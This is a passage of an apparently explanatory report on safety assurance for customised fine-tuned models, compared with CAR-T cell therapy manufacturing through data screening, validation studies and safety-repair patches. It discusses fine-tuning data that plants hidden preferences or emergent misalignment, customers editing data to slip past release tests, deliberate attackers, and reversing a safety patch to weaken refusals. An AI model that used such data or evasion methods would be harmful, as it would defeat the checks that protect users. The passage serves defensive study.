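The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan prediction was right about the direction but far off on the size, and a provider that tolerated preferences of up to 25 per cent would have approved the data. The New York prediction was wrong about the direction. Training on ordinary data also nearly eliminated the New York preference, reducing it to 0.8 per cent, so the drop was probably a side effect of training in general, which the method does not imitate.

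Even the good predictions are less impressive than they look, because the team tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A provider that has not trained the model yet cannot know which value is best. In a series of trials with the Reagan data, the prediction depended heavily on α. It was 15 to 19 per cent at α = 1 and 18 to 21 per cent at α = 2. At α = 3 the model began to produce nonsense, and the prediction fell to between 0 and 12 per cent. To test the method fairly, the team would have to choose α using some data sets and then predict the results for others.

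The method also overestimated the loss of safety from harmless instructions. For examples that discussed safety topics, it predicted that 47.3 per cent of answers would be unsafe, but the rate after training was 41.9 per cent, hardly above the original 40.8. Subtracting the average instead of adding it also raised the rate, to as much as 48 per cent. If opposite changes have the same effect, the rise is weak evidence of what the data will teach the model.

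Real customer data would be even harder to check because it may mix biased and unbiased examples, whereas every example in each biased set came from a biased source. If only 1 per cent of a customer's examples carried a hidden preference, they would shift the average only a hundredth as much, but they might still affect the trained model.

### Removing the risky examples

A provider can also score each example separately and remove the worst. DataShield does this with the compliance direction, v. For each request in the training data, it compares the model's activity on the answer in the data, h(y′), with its activity on the answer it would have given anyway, h(y):

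score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

A high score means training on the example would push the model towards compliance. To save time, the program estimates h(y) from the activity at the end of the request instead of generating an answer.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of two collections, removed the 20 per cent with the highest scores and trained three models on the rest. The table gives the harmful compliance rates on one set of direct requests.

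| Model and data | Original model | Trained on all examples | Trained after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped in every case, but only the first model came close to its original level. On Dolly, the filtered models still carried out about half or more of the harmful requests.

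Reddy and colleagues score each training example by its gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. An example is suspect if its gradient resembles those of known unsafe answers. The team simplified the calculation enough to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors. They removed the most suspect 20 per cent, trained small models on the rest, and tested those models with an automated attack that adds an optimised string to each harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7 to 37 per cent for a Qwen model and from 38 to 30 per cent for a Llama model. Having a language model read the examples and choose which to remove made almost no difference, with success rates of 47.3 and 39 per cent.

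Removing more data did not always help. For the Llama model, the success rate rose back to 39 per cent when the team removed 40 per cent of the examples, possibly because the filter had started discarding examples that support safety.

The two studies' findings also differ on what risky examples look like. Zhang and colleagues found that risky examples tended to have longer answers, but Reddy and colleagues found that the removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in about half of the main subsets they examined. A customer therefore cannot rely on a simple rule when choosing data.

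Gradient tracing was much less successful with emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested whether insecure code had gradients more like those of the harmful answers than secure code did. In models that were already misaligned, the AUC was 0.60 for Qwen and 0.87 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance. Before fine-tuning, it was only 0.55 and 0.43. The method could help explain a failure afterwards, at least for Mistral, but it would have given almost no warning.

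### What screening can rule out

Screening works best for problems that a test can find in the material itself. A laboratory can reject a collection with too few living T cells. An insurer can search its training data for clients' names, and if a name does not appear there, the model cannot have learned it from fine-tuning.

It is much harder to rule out a kind of behaviour, because the tester has to know what to look for. Data2Behavior needs a question about the right trait, since asking about animals would not reveal the preference for Reagan. DataShield and gradient tracing need examples of the harm in question, and good results in detecting general harmful requests do not show that the data are free of other problems. Screening is also less effective against customers who try to evade it than against accidents.

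For most customised models, it is better to test the data by training on them and examining the result. Wang, Xu and colleagues needed about seven and a half minutes of computing for a prediction on Qwen3-14B, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for training. Screening the data therefore saves a provider at most about half an hour, and the provider still has to test the finished model. The saving is larger for a company with an expensive training run, such as Thomson Reuters.

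A CAR-T manufacturer has much more to gain from checking first, since a trial run would take weeks and use up some of the patient's cells.

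## Validating the process instead of each product

Tests of the starting material and the finished product examine one unit at a time. Manufacturers also study the process that all units share, which gives them reason to expect a good unit before they make it. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish that the process can consistently deliver a quality product.

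US law requires process validation for medicines of every kind. A drug made by methods that do not meet the manufacturing rules counts as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. FDA reasons that tests alone cannot adequately assure quality, which has to come from the design of the product and control over each step. Manufacturers validate a process in three stages: they design it, show that it works under commercial conditions, and keep checking that it still does.

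### Why living cells make it necessary

Manufacturers cannot sterilise living cells at the end of production, so no later step can correct a lapse in hygiene. The FDA therefore requires them to validate their aseptic technique before it licenses a CAR-T product.

Laboratories usually show that a process keeps the product sterile by running a media fill. Staff go through the whole procedure, with the same tubes, connections and pauses, but use nutrient broth in place of the product, then incubate the broth and look for microbial growth. The laboratory can incubate all of the broth, whereas it can spare only a small sample of a patient's cells for testing.

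Validation supplements the tests on each lot. Every CAR-T lot still needs a sterility test, and FDA requires a potency test on every lot of a licensed cell or gene therapy. A manufacturer may use another approach to potency only after showing that it gives at least as much assurance. Using both validation and lot testing reduces the risk of releasing a contaminated lot more than either does alone, because a clean media fill in March can't show whether a technician touched a connector in June, and the sterility test on the June lot may miss a few bacteria.

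### Practising on healthy cells

The second stage includes qualification runs, which are full production runs under commercial conditions, with extra sampling and pass criteria fixed in advance. For an autologous product, the manufacturer has to decide whose cells to use in these runs, because patients need their own cells for treatment.

Many validation runs use cells from healthy donors, or material left over from patients. *Outlook of Cell Gene Therapies Development and Approval* (Iglesias-Lopez, Vallano and Agustí, 2026) reviews the 14 genetically modified cell therapies approved in the United States or the European Union by the end of 2024, all made from the patient's own cells. In some cases, regulators accepted small-scale runs with healthy cells for exploring the effects of different settings, but not as fully representative of full-scale production. A manufacturer that uses healthy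 cells has to show, from development or trial data, that the results are representative of products made from patients' cells.

This caution is justified because T cells from patients who have had chemotherapy multiply less than those from healthy people and become exhausted sooner, according to *Donor T cells for CAR T cell therapy*. Of the 22 manufacturing failures in Leipzig, most came from insufficient growth, and Vučinić and colleagues traced only one to microbial contamination. In five others, the mycoplasma test gave no usable result. Healthy cells are therefore a poor substitute for checking whether a patient's cells will grow, though they are a good one for checking how staff handle the product, because microbes get in the same way whoever the cells belong to.

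In-process controls, such as counting cells to decide when to harvest, can compensate for some differences between patients. Because such a process includes rules as well as fixed values, validation runs should test those rules across the range of cells that patients will supply, including slow-growing cells, which healthy donors seldom provide.

*Manufacture of Clinical-Grade CD19-Specific T Cells Stably Expressing Chimeric Antigen Receptor* reports three validation runs of a CAR-T product using cells from two healthy donors, so two of the runs used the same person's cells. If success depends mainly on the donor, the three runs are closer to two pieces of evidence than to three.

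The other study, *GMP-Grade Manufacturing and Quality Control*, covered a treatment for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The team made the product 143 times in about four months, using 42 donor eyes. The team required at least 80 technically valid productions, acceptable average values, at least 75 per cent of productions within the limits, and success in at least the last six productions. A process that failed one time in four would have an 18 per cent chance of succeeding six times in a row. The team also used the same productions to improve the process and define the release criteria, so they were not 143 independent trials of one finished process. But repetition on this scale is rare in cell therapy, and it gave the team far more chances to find problems than three runs would have.

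### What three successes prove

For decades, manufacturers commonly treated three successful batches in a row as enough to validate a process. ISPE's *Stage 2 Process Validation*, a discussion paper from an association of pharmaceutical engineers, points out that three batches do not always provide strong confidence in later ones.

Quality Magazine recommends choosing the sample size for process validation with the calculation used earlier for test prompts. The table below gives the results for production runs instead of prompts. Its last column shows how likely a mediocre process is to pass.

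| Successful runs in a row | Failure rates ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that a process failing 10% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% | 73% |
| 10 | Above 26% | 35% |
| 29 | Above 10% | 5% |
| 59 | Above 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | Above 1% | Practically zero |

Three successes are thus compatible with a process that fails more often than it works. At the Leipzig failure rate of 39 per cent, three collections in a row would all succeed 22 per cent of the time. Bioprocess Online's *How To Establish The Number Of Runs Required For Process Validation* calculates that showing a 90 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 runs (the exact figure is 29), and calls this neither practical nor cost-effective.

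Even 299 successful runs support a claim of 99 per cent reliability only if future runs resemble them. If all 299 used healthy cells, the result would apply only to healthy cells.

### What earlier knowledge adds

In its May 2026 guidance on cell and gene therapies, FDA confirms that its rules set no minimum number of qualification runs. The manufacturer has to justify the number it chooses based on how well it understands the product and process, how complex the process is and what controls are in place. It can also cite experience with sufficiently similar products. If production is limited, FDA may let the manufacturer finish the qualification study after approval and sell lots from the study in the meantime, as long as each lot passes its release tests and is within its shelf life.

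Even with this flexibility, FDA expects a licence application to include data from qualification runs. Iglesias-Lopez and colleagues analysed US reviews that predate the new guidance and found that process validation accounted for 13 per cent of the quality issues FDA raised.

Manufacturers have no agreed method for using what they know about a process to decide how many validation runs it needs. *Advancing AAV vector manufacturing*, a review of gene-therapy production, found no harmonised standard. ISPE suggests rating the risk that remains after development and using that rating to choose the number of runs. In one of its examples, a process with minimal risk needs one or two runs, a low-risk process three, a moderate-risk process five and a high-risk process ten. If the risk is severe, the manufacturer should return to development.

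Suppose a manufacturer has made 40 successful lots of one product and then makes three successful lots of a similar new one. If the old lots count fully, the manufacturer has 43 successes and can rule out failure rates above 7 per cent. If each old lot counts as half a new one, it can rule out only rates above 12 per cent, and if each counts as a tenth, only rates above 35 per cent. Nearly all the assurance comes from the judgement that the two products are alike, which three new lots can do little to test.

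Measurements also contain more information than passes and failures. A lot that is 96 per cent viable against a minimum of 70 is more reassuring than one at 71, though both pass. Engineers express this margin as a capability index. For a property with only a lower limit, it is

Cpk = (average − limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

If results follow a bell curve, a process with a Cpk of 1 produces about one lot in 740 below the limit. ISPE calculates that 11 lots with a measured Cpk of at least 1.6 give 95 per cent confidence that the true value is at least 1. Showing the same failure rate by counting successes would take about 2,200 lots. The smaller number depends on assuming a bell curve, and 11 lots cannot show that extreme results follow one. For example, a patient whose cells hardly grow may fall outside the curve.

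A few runs also give a poor idea of normal variation. Suppose a manufacturer has measured n lots and will make one more under the same conditions. The new lot is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so the chance that it is neither the highest nor the lowest is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

Even if nothing has changed, the next lot has a 50 per cent chance of falling outside the range of the first three. After nine lots, that chance drops to 20 per cent.

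*FDA finalizes guidance on CMC flexibilities for cell and gene therapies* (Craven, 2026) quotes Ben Beneski, the chief technical officer of Allogene Therapeutics, on a batch that came close to its limit. The company first suspected a manufacturing problem, but it "was just normal variability". Kimberly Schultz of FDA recommended that manufacturers set very wide limits during development and consult FDA about any lot outside them. She added that developers of autologous products need experience across the range of patients before they set commercial limits.

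### The same study for a fine-tuning recipe

A provider that fine-tunes models for many customers could validate its recipe in much the same way:

1. Fix the recipe, including the version of the base model, the rank of the adapter, the size of each training step, the rule for when to stop, any filter on the data and the settings at which customers will use the model.
2. Draw 299 data sets at random from those that customers have submitted, with their permission, and give each run a new random seed.
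3. Write down which results will count as a failure.
4. Train 299 models and test each one much more thoroughly than in a routine release.

If all 299 pass, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of models made this way would pass the same test. If one fails, the provider can't make that claim. A study that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs 628. The provider has to choose one of these plans beforehand, because a provider that keeps adding runs until the results look good will sometimes succeed by luck.

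A software company could easily afford 299 fine-tuning runs, a number that would be infeasible for CAR-T cells. At the $38 per run that Fraser and colleagues paid, training 299 models would cost about $11,000. Testing each model on 30,000 prompts, at the $30 per model listed in the earlier table, would add about $9,000. At the training times that Wang, Xu and colleagues reported, the runs would take 140 to 210 hours in sequence, or less than a day on ten sets of hardware.

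The provider can also practise on real customer data. Copying a data set takes nothing away from the customer, so the provider doesn't need a substitute like the healthy donor cells used in cell therapy. It can also train on the same data repeatedly, whereas a CAR-T manufacturer can split one collection of cells a few times at most. By training ten times on each of 30 data sets, the provider could find out how much of the variation comes from the customers' data and how much from the random seed.

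A test that permits no harmful answers can fail models that are well within the limit. If the limit is one harmful answer in 1,000 and the test uses 3,000 prompts, a model that gives one harmful answer in 10,000 would still fail 26 per cent of the time. A study of 299 such models would produce about 78 failures. The provider could use a longer test that allows a few harmful answers, as long as it still rules out models above the limit.

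Averaging over all the models would hide the failures that matter most. If one of the 299 models carried out half of all harmful requests and the others none, the average rate would be only 0.17 per cent. That low average would not help the customer with the bad model, so the study has to judge each model separately.

#### Why each model still needs a test

Even after a perfect validation study, up to 1 per cent of models could be unsafe, or up to 1,000 for a provider with 100,000 models. A release test that catches 80 per cent of unsafe models would reduce 1,000 to 200. The earlier example of a release test assumed that 1 per cent of models were unsafe, whereas a validation study would put an upper limit on this share.

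Validation may allow a shorter individual test, though, which matters most for a service that trains a model for each user. The provider could give the $30 test to 299 models and a 30-cent test of 300 prompts to the rest. For a million users, the total cost would fall from $30 million to about $309,000. The short test reliably catches only models that fail on at least 1 in 100 requests, so the assurance against rarer failures would come almost entirely from the validation study. That seems reasonable for a writing assistant, but not for a model that gives medical advice.

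### When future models differ from the ones in the study

The calculation treats each new customer as another random draw from the group in the study. But the customers who agree to share their data may not be typical, since hospitals and law firms often cannot share theirs. If 2 per cent of customers have a kind of data missing from the study, and the recipe always fails on it, at least 2 per cent of models will be bad, however many runs in the study succeeded.

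Many data sets may also come from a few firms. A provider that tests 300 data sets from 20 insurers learns more about those 20 than about insurers in general. The three CAR-T runs from two donors have the same limitation. The provider should sample firms first and then data sets within them. It could also run a separate study for each type of customer. Ten studies of 299 models each would cost about $200,000, which a large provider could afford. A hospital that cannot release its data could run the recipe and the tests on its own machines and report only the results.

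The recipe also has to stay the same. Customers can often choose the number of passes over the data, but a study at three passes doesn't show that ten are safe, because longer training can make a model less safe, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found. The provider can either fix the number or validate the whole permitted range, with enough runs at the extremes. The provider also has to control its own changes, because an update to the training software or to the program that marks the answers could alter the results without any customer noticing.

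When a model is blocked, the customer may edit the fine-tuning data until a version passes, and the edits may remove what the test detects without removing the problem. The models that reach users will then be worse than those in the study, whose data came from customers who were not trying to pass a test. Cell therapy does not carry this risk, because a patient's cells do not change in response to a failed lot.

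Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for by sampling. If one customer in 1,000 submits data designed to make the model harmful, a provider with 100,000 customers will have about 100 such attackers, but a sample of 299 customers will include none of them 74 per cent of the time. A larger sample would include some, but only those using today's methods. Attackers look for data on which the recipe fails, so the failure rate for random customers hardly limits an attacker's chance of success. The provider can pay specialists to construct such data sets and can report the results separately, as evidence about attackers of similar skill.

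For ordinary customers, the best protection against gradual change is to repeat the study. FDA expects drug manufacturers to collect and analyse data on the process for as long as they use it, even as materials, equipment and staff change. A provider could repeat its study on a new sample of customers every few months for about $20,000 each time. If models from the new sample did worse, the provider would know that the old result no longer applied.

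### Comparability after a change

Manufacturers eventually change their process, for example to raise the yield or to move to a larger plant. They then have to show comparability, meaning that products made after the change are highly similar to those made before, though not necessarily identical, and that any differences do not harm quality, safety or efficacy. If they cannot, FDA may ask for new animal or clinical studies.

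According to FDA, it is typically not enough to show that the new product passes the existing release tests. The tests' limits are often wide, so quality can fall without any lot failing. The tests may also leave out the property that changed. In FDA's example, new growth signals change how fast the cells multiply but may also alter the mix of cell types and how activated the cells are.

Patients differ so much that comparing new lots with old ones can mislead. *A comparison of two manufacturing methods in the phase I COBALT study* reports on ten patients' products, five made by each of two processes. The average yield was 123 million CAR-T cells with one process and 507 million with the other. The collected cells looked similar in both groups, but with five patients in each, differences between the patients could still explain some of the gap in yield. FDA recommends splitting one donor's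 cells into two portions and putting one through each process.

Comparability accounted for 19 per cent of the major quality objections in the European reviews that Iglesias-Lopez and colleagues studied. In some cases, manufacturers could not fully explain the differences between processes, and regulators approved the product on condition that the manufacturer later supply more safety and efficacy data.

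#### Which evidence survives a new base model

For customised models, the largest routine change is a new base model. After GPT-4o shuts down in January 2027, for example, customers who want to replace their fine-tuned models will have to train on a different base model. The table shows what happens to the evidence they have collected.

| Evidence | After the base model changes |
|---|---|
| Search of the training data for client names or insecure code | Still valid if the data are the same |
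| Risk scores based on the old model's activity or gradients | Lapse, because they depend on that model |
| Validation of the recipe | Lapses, because the base model is part of the recipe |
| Release test of the customer's model | Lapses, because the customer will have a different model |
| Inspection of adapter weights | Lapses until someone recalibrates it |
| Test prompts and stored requests | Reusable, but the new model has to answer them |
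| Accuracy of the program that marks the answers | Needs a new check, since the style of the answers may differ |
| Pilot with the customer's staff | Relevant only if the new model proves comparable |

FDA generally treats a change to the CAR itself, or a switch from the patient's own cells to donor cells, as creating a new product. Replacing a base model also creates a new product, because nearly all of the finished model's weights are different. Most of the earlier evidence about behaviour no longer applies, and the evidence that still does concerns the data and the testing tools. A small update to the training software is more like a small change in the volume of culture medium, for which FDA generally accepts data on cell growth and viability.

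The split-donor method works even better for models. The provider can train both the old and new base models on each customer's data set and compare the results. Suppose harmful compliance rates vary between customers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the difference between the old and new model for the same customer has a standard deviation of only 3. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average rise of one point, the provider would need about 1,570 customers per model if each model were tested on different customers, but only about 70 in total if both were tested on the same ones. These figures are invented, but using the same customers helps whenever customers differ more from each other than the two versions of their models do.

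The old model must still be running for the comparison, so a customer of a closed service has to finish the comparison before the shutdown date. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can use its validated version indefinitely. This is a considerable advantage when the evidence was expensive to collect, but the company must then forgo improvements or pay for a new comparison.

### Approving changes in advance

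A medical device that learns from new data would be hard to keep up to date if every change needed a new approval. FDA therefore lets the manufacturer of a device that contains AI submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

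A plan contains a list of the specific changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their acceptance limits, and how users receive the update.

A manufacturer might want to retrain a program that detects fractures in X-rays for each hospital that uses it. The protocol might require at least 2,000 local images, a separate set of images for testing, and a detection rate no lower than the original program's. If the retrained version at one hospital misses more fractures than the original, the manufacturer cannot install it, and the hospital keeps the old version. FDA's guidance explicitly includes such local changes, in which the same device develops differently at different sites or for different patients, so the plan is a close regulatory precedent for customised models. FDA approves the procedure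 once, and each resulting version must then pass its own test.

Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022. FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Manufacturers may still submit a device without a plan and apply for approval of significant changes as they arise.

The scheme applies only to medical devices, so it doesn't cover an insurer's claims model or a personal writing assistant. Planned changes must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer could plan to retrain its fracture program on images from a new type of scanner, but not to turn it into a program that diagnoses cancer. A plan to switch to whatever base model is best next year would probably be too vague, because nobody could say in advance what might go wrong. A significant change to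 the plan generally needs a new review.

Approval in advance also leaves the manufacturer to run the tests and judge the results. FDA can inspect the records later, but it does not check each new version before it is used on patients. How well the plan protects patients therefore depends on its protocol. If the 2,000 local images include hardly any of children, the retrained program could pass and still miss fractures in children.

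For other customised models, a provider and a large customer could write a similar plan into their contract. The plan could permit retraining on new data of the same kind with the validated recipe, require a release test each time, and treat a new base model as a new product that needs a side-by-side comparison. The customer would know which updates the provider could make without its consent, and the provider could make routine updates quickly. But without a regulator, the customer would need the right to see the test results or to appoint someone who can.

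## Limiting how much each product can differ

Manufacturers can also make the individual part of each product smaller, so that they can test more of the product once for everyone. In cell therapy, they can use a donor's cells, or inject a standard product that makes CAR-T cells inside the patient's body. AI developers can replace most of a private adapter with shared components, or limit how fine-tuning changes the weights.

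### One donor, many patients

The manufacturer of an allogeneic product can screen healthy donors for good T cells and make many doses from one donor in advance, as *Breakthrough for Anticancer Immunotherapy* explains. Larger lots also ease the shortage of material for tests. The search described earlier for a one-in-a-million defect would use 6 per cent of a single dose, but only 0.06 per cent of a lot of 100 doses. But a fault that the tests miss could reach 100 patients instead of one.

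Donor cells also bring new risks. They may attack the recipient's tissues, which is called graft-versus-host disease. Developers can prevent this by disabling the receptor that the donor's T cells use to recognise those tissues as foreign. The recipient's immune system may also destroy the donor cells. To hide them from the recipient's T cells, some developers delete a gene called B2M, which removes markers that those T cells detect. Natural killer cells attack cells that lack these markers, so developers may have to make another change to protect the donor cells. *Engineering the next generation of CAR T- cells* warns that editing several genes can cause mutations in the wrong places and rearrange chromosomes.

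A manufacturer can check these edits thoroughly because it does so only once per lot. But tests on the lot cannot show how quickly a particular patient will reject the cells. According to *Adoptive cell therapies in solid tumors*, donor cells still do not last as long as the patient's own cells in patients with a working immune system.

The 2025 review *Allogeneic CART progress* found no approved allogeneic CAR-T product. In early trials of UCART19, an allogeneic product, 67 per cent of 21 leukaemia patients had a complete response, but some patients died from the treatment. *T-cell redirecting therapies in lung cancer* describes a trial of ALLO-316 in advanced kidney cancer, in which 33 per cent of the patients whose tumours carried a lot of the target protein responded. Nobody in the trial developed graft-versus-host disease, but 84 per cent of patients had severe side effects and three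 died from the treatment.

Some developers use gamma-delta T cells, a less common type of T cell. *From innate-like to innate* reports on a lymphoma trial in which four of six evaluable patients went into complete remission, again without graft-versus-host disease. With so few patients, the true remission rate could be from 22 to 96 per cent. *Adicet Bio CAR-T sparks lupus remissions in early trial* (Incorvaia, 2026) reports that more than half of the lupus patients given the allogeneic product prula-cel went into remission. Developers seem to be controlling graft-versus-host disease, but these trials are too small to show how often donor cells fail or cause rare harm.

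### Making the cells inside the patient

In the other approach, called in vivo CAR-T therapy, an injected carrier delivers the CAR gene, or temporary instructions for making the CAR, to T cells in the body. Dhakal (2026) points out in *Dr Dhakal on the Investigation of Novel CAR T-Cell Therapy Approaches* that this avoids both collecting cells and the chemotherapy that patients normally receive before a CAR-T cell infusion.

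*In Vivo mRNA-Lipid Nanoparticle CAR-T Cell Engineering* describes two main kinds of carrier. A viral vector inserts the gene into the cell's DNA, so the effect lasts. A lipid nanoparticle, a tiny fatty droplet, carries mRNA, which the cell uses for a while and then breaks down. Nanoparticles avoid the risk of inserting the gene at a harmful place in the DNA, but the patient may need repeated doses.

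The evidence in patients is still early. *Resistance mechanisms and translational bottlenecks in CAR-T cell therapy* lists phase 1 trials in B-cell cancers and multiple myeloma, and describes delivery precision, duration of effect and safety as unresolved. In September, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *In-vivo-CAR-T-Zelltherapie lindert mehrere neurologische Autoimmunerkrankungen* (2026) reported that the approach had relieved several neurological autoimmune diseases.

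The injected product can be tested like an ordinary medicine, since one lot serves many patients and the manufacturer can keep samples. The CAR-T cells it creates inside the body still vary because they come from the patient's own T cells, and no one can test them before they start to act. Technicians also can't select the types of cell they want, as they can in a factory.

Poor cell growth caused most of the manufacturing failures in Leipzig. It would presumably also weaken the effect of an injection, but doctors would see a poor response instead of a failed lot.

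The vector could also modify the wrong cell, as happened with the leukaemic cell that caused a relapse after Kymriah. In the body, no one can remove leukaemic cells beforehand, so safety depends on how precisely the vector targets T cells. With mRNA, the modification would at least be temporary.

### Eight numbers per user

The AI counterpart is to share most of what a private adapter contains. Sui and colleagues first compared adapters trained separately for different users. They found that 32 shared directions accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the strength of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with less than 1 per cent for random directions.

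Their system, LINEUP, published in October 2026, therefore trains 32 shared "factors", each a small LoRA adapter of rank 4, on data from many users. When a new user arrives, it personalises the model in two stages:

1. The program summarises the user's history as 256 numbers and uses them to score how relevant each factor is. For each request, it adjusts the scores to the text of the request, picks four factors and mixes them.
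2. The program computes a code of eight numbers from the history and refines it in ten short training steps. Shared matrices turn this code into a correction to the model's internal activity.

As formulas, the change to a layer's weights and the correction to its activity are

D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

h′ = h + V · c

where the F are the chosen factors, the w are their shares in the mixture, V is a shared matrix and c is the user's code. Only c is trained for the individual user. The correction applies at between one and three layers, depending on the task.

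The table compares LINEUP with other methods at predicting how a user would tag a film and how a journalist would categorise a news article.

| Method | Film tags correct | News categories correct | Trained storage per user | Total for 1,024 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 47.0% | 78.3% | None | None |
| Retrieval of one past record | 55.2% | 81.7% | None | None |
| Private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 8.39 MB | 8.60 GB |
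| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 16 bytes | 151.2 MB |

LINEUP also did best on the other four tasks, which included writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. The storage figures leave out the user's history, but LINEUP needs at least a summary of that history to choose the factors.

The small code also helps protect privacy, because 16 bytes can hold only a few words, while an 8-megabyte adapter has room to memorise confidential letters. However, the shared factors are much larger and could memorise some of the user data they were trained on. A fault in a factor would also reach every user whose history selects it, much as a fault in a donor lot could reach every recipient.

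The results come from Llama-2-7B, an old model, with about 100 test users or fewer per task. Sui and colleagues trained the system separately for each task, so eight numbers may be too few for a general assistant. They also measured only accuracy and similarity to the user's own text, so it is unknown whether LINEUP is safer than private adapters.

### Testing a grid of codes

Each code has only eight numbers, so a provider could try to test the whole range of codes in advance. Sui and colleagues prove a limit on how far the training steps can move a code from its starting point. With common training settings, this limit is between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the task. The starting point is also limited, because the program scales the summary of the history to a fixed length before computing the starting point. A provider can therefore work out the range in which all codes must lie.

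Suppose it tests a low, a middle and a high value for each of the eight numbers. That makes

3⁸ = 6,561

combinations. At the prices used earlier, a test of 300 prompts for each combination would cost about $2,000, and a test of 30,000 prompts about $197,000, compared with $30 million for a million private adapters.

Real codes will mostly fall between the tested ones, though, and nothing guarantees how the model behaves there. If neighbouring values on the grid are one unit apart, a code in the middle of a grid cell is half a unit away in each of the eight dimensions. Its distance from the nearest tested code is

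√(8 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.41

so it is further from any tested code than neighbouring tested codes are from each other. Halving the gaps takes five values per number and 390,625 combinations, which would cost $11.7 million with the longer test. Even then, the provider would need a proof that behaviour changes only slowly as the code changes.

A simpler solution is to round every user's code to one of the 6,561 tested codes, so that no user gets an untested one. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since leaving out the code altogether lowered accuracy on film tags only from 64.5 to 63.4 per cent.

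That small loss also shows that most of the personalisation comes from the factors, which the grid does not cover. There are 35,960 ways to choose four of the 32 factors. Combined with the 6,561 codes, that makes about 236 million possibilities, before counting the different mixtures. Testing each one with 300 prompts would cost about $71 million.

A provider would do better to test the complete system with the histories of 299 randomly chosen users, as in the validation study described earlier. It could also use the grid to look for extreme codes that a random sample would miss.

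### Repairing an adapter after training

A customer who needs a full adapter can still limit what it changes. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) repairs the adapter after training. It starts by comparing the weights of two published versions of the same model, one from before its safety training and one from after. The difference roughly indicates which directions matter for safety.

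The program splits the adapter's change to each layer into four parts. One part lies within these directions on both the input and the output side of the layer, and the program keeps it unchanged. The other three lie outside them on one or both sides, and the program multiplies each by

γ = 1 / (1 + E / R), with R = E₀ + 0.05 · T

where E is the strength of the part (the sum of its squared entries), E₀ is the strength of the part that stays unchanged, and T is the strength of all four together. Suppose E₀ is 1 and only one other part is present. If its strength is 0.1, it keeps 91 per cent of its size. If its strength is 3, it keeps only 29 per cent. The method therefore mainly shrinks parts that dominate the change.

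To test the method, the team trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions, mixed with 1,000 harmful examples. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests and, as a measure of usefulness, their scores for following instructions. SafeLoRA and RESTA are older repair methods.

| | Llama 3B: harmful | Llama 3B: useful | Gemma 4B: harmful | Gemma 4B: useful |
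|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

On Llama, CSULoRA removed the added harm but lost about 40 per cent of the gain in usefulness, while on Gemma it lost none of that gain. SafeLoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, so good results on one model are weak evidence that a method will work on another.

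The team detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. A harmful answer that contained an apology could therefore count as safe, and a harmless answer without one could count as harmful. They trained with only one random seed. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say that the method is not a formal guarantee of safe behaviour. The method also requires the weights from before safety training, which many developers do not publish.

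### One patch for many models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, make one repair for a whole family of models. They give the original model harmful and harmless prompts and calculate the average difference in its internal activity, scaled to length one. This is the safety direction, v. The patch then changes the weights W of selected layers by

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

The patch strengthens the layer's existing output in the direction v. At λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, that part of the output grows by 20 per cent. The patch needs no training, and an operator can add it to any model fine-tuned from the same original.

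Han and Takahashi tried it on public fine-tuned models whose training they had not controlled. For eight versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the original model's 55.8. The score for answering harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 27.9. The general ability score did not change, but it started so low (7.3) that the test could hardly have detected a loss. Three of the eight models got worse on the average of all four measures, the fourth being refusal to help with cyberattacks.

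The side effects were larger in other tests. On versions of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and general ability by 2.5. When v was calculated differently, the patch made small Qwen models 26.8 points better at refusing to help with cyberattacks but 21.8 points worse at answering harmless requests. The marks from the three AI judges all matched on only 22.4 per cent of the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

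A repaired model is a new model and has to pass the release test again. Because the patch makes some models worse, a provider should compare each model with and without the patch instead of applying it automatically. The provider should also protect the patch, because anyone who reverses its sign can use it to weaken refusals.

### Small adapters with large effects

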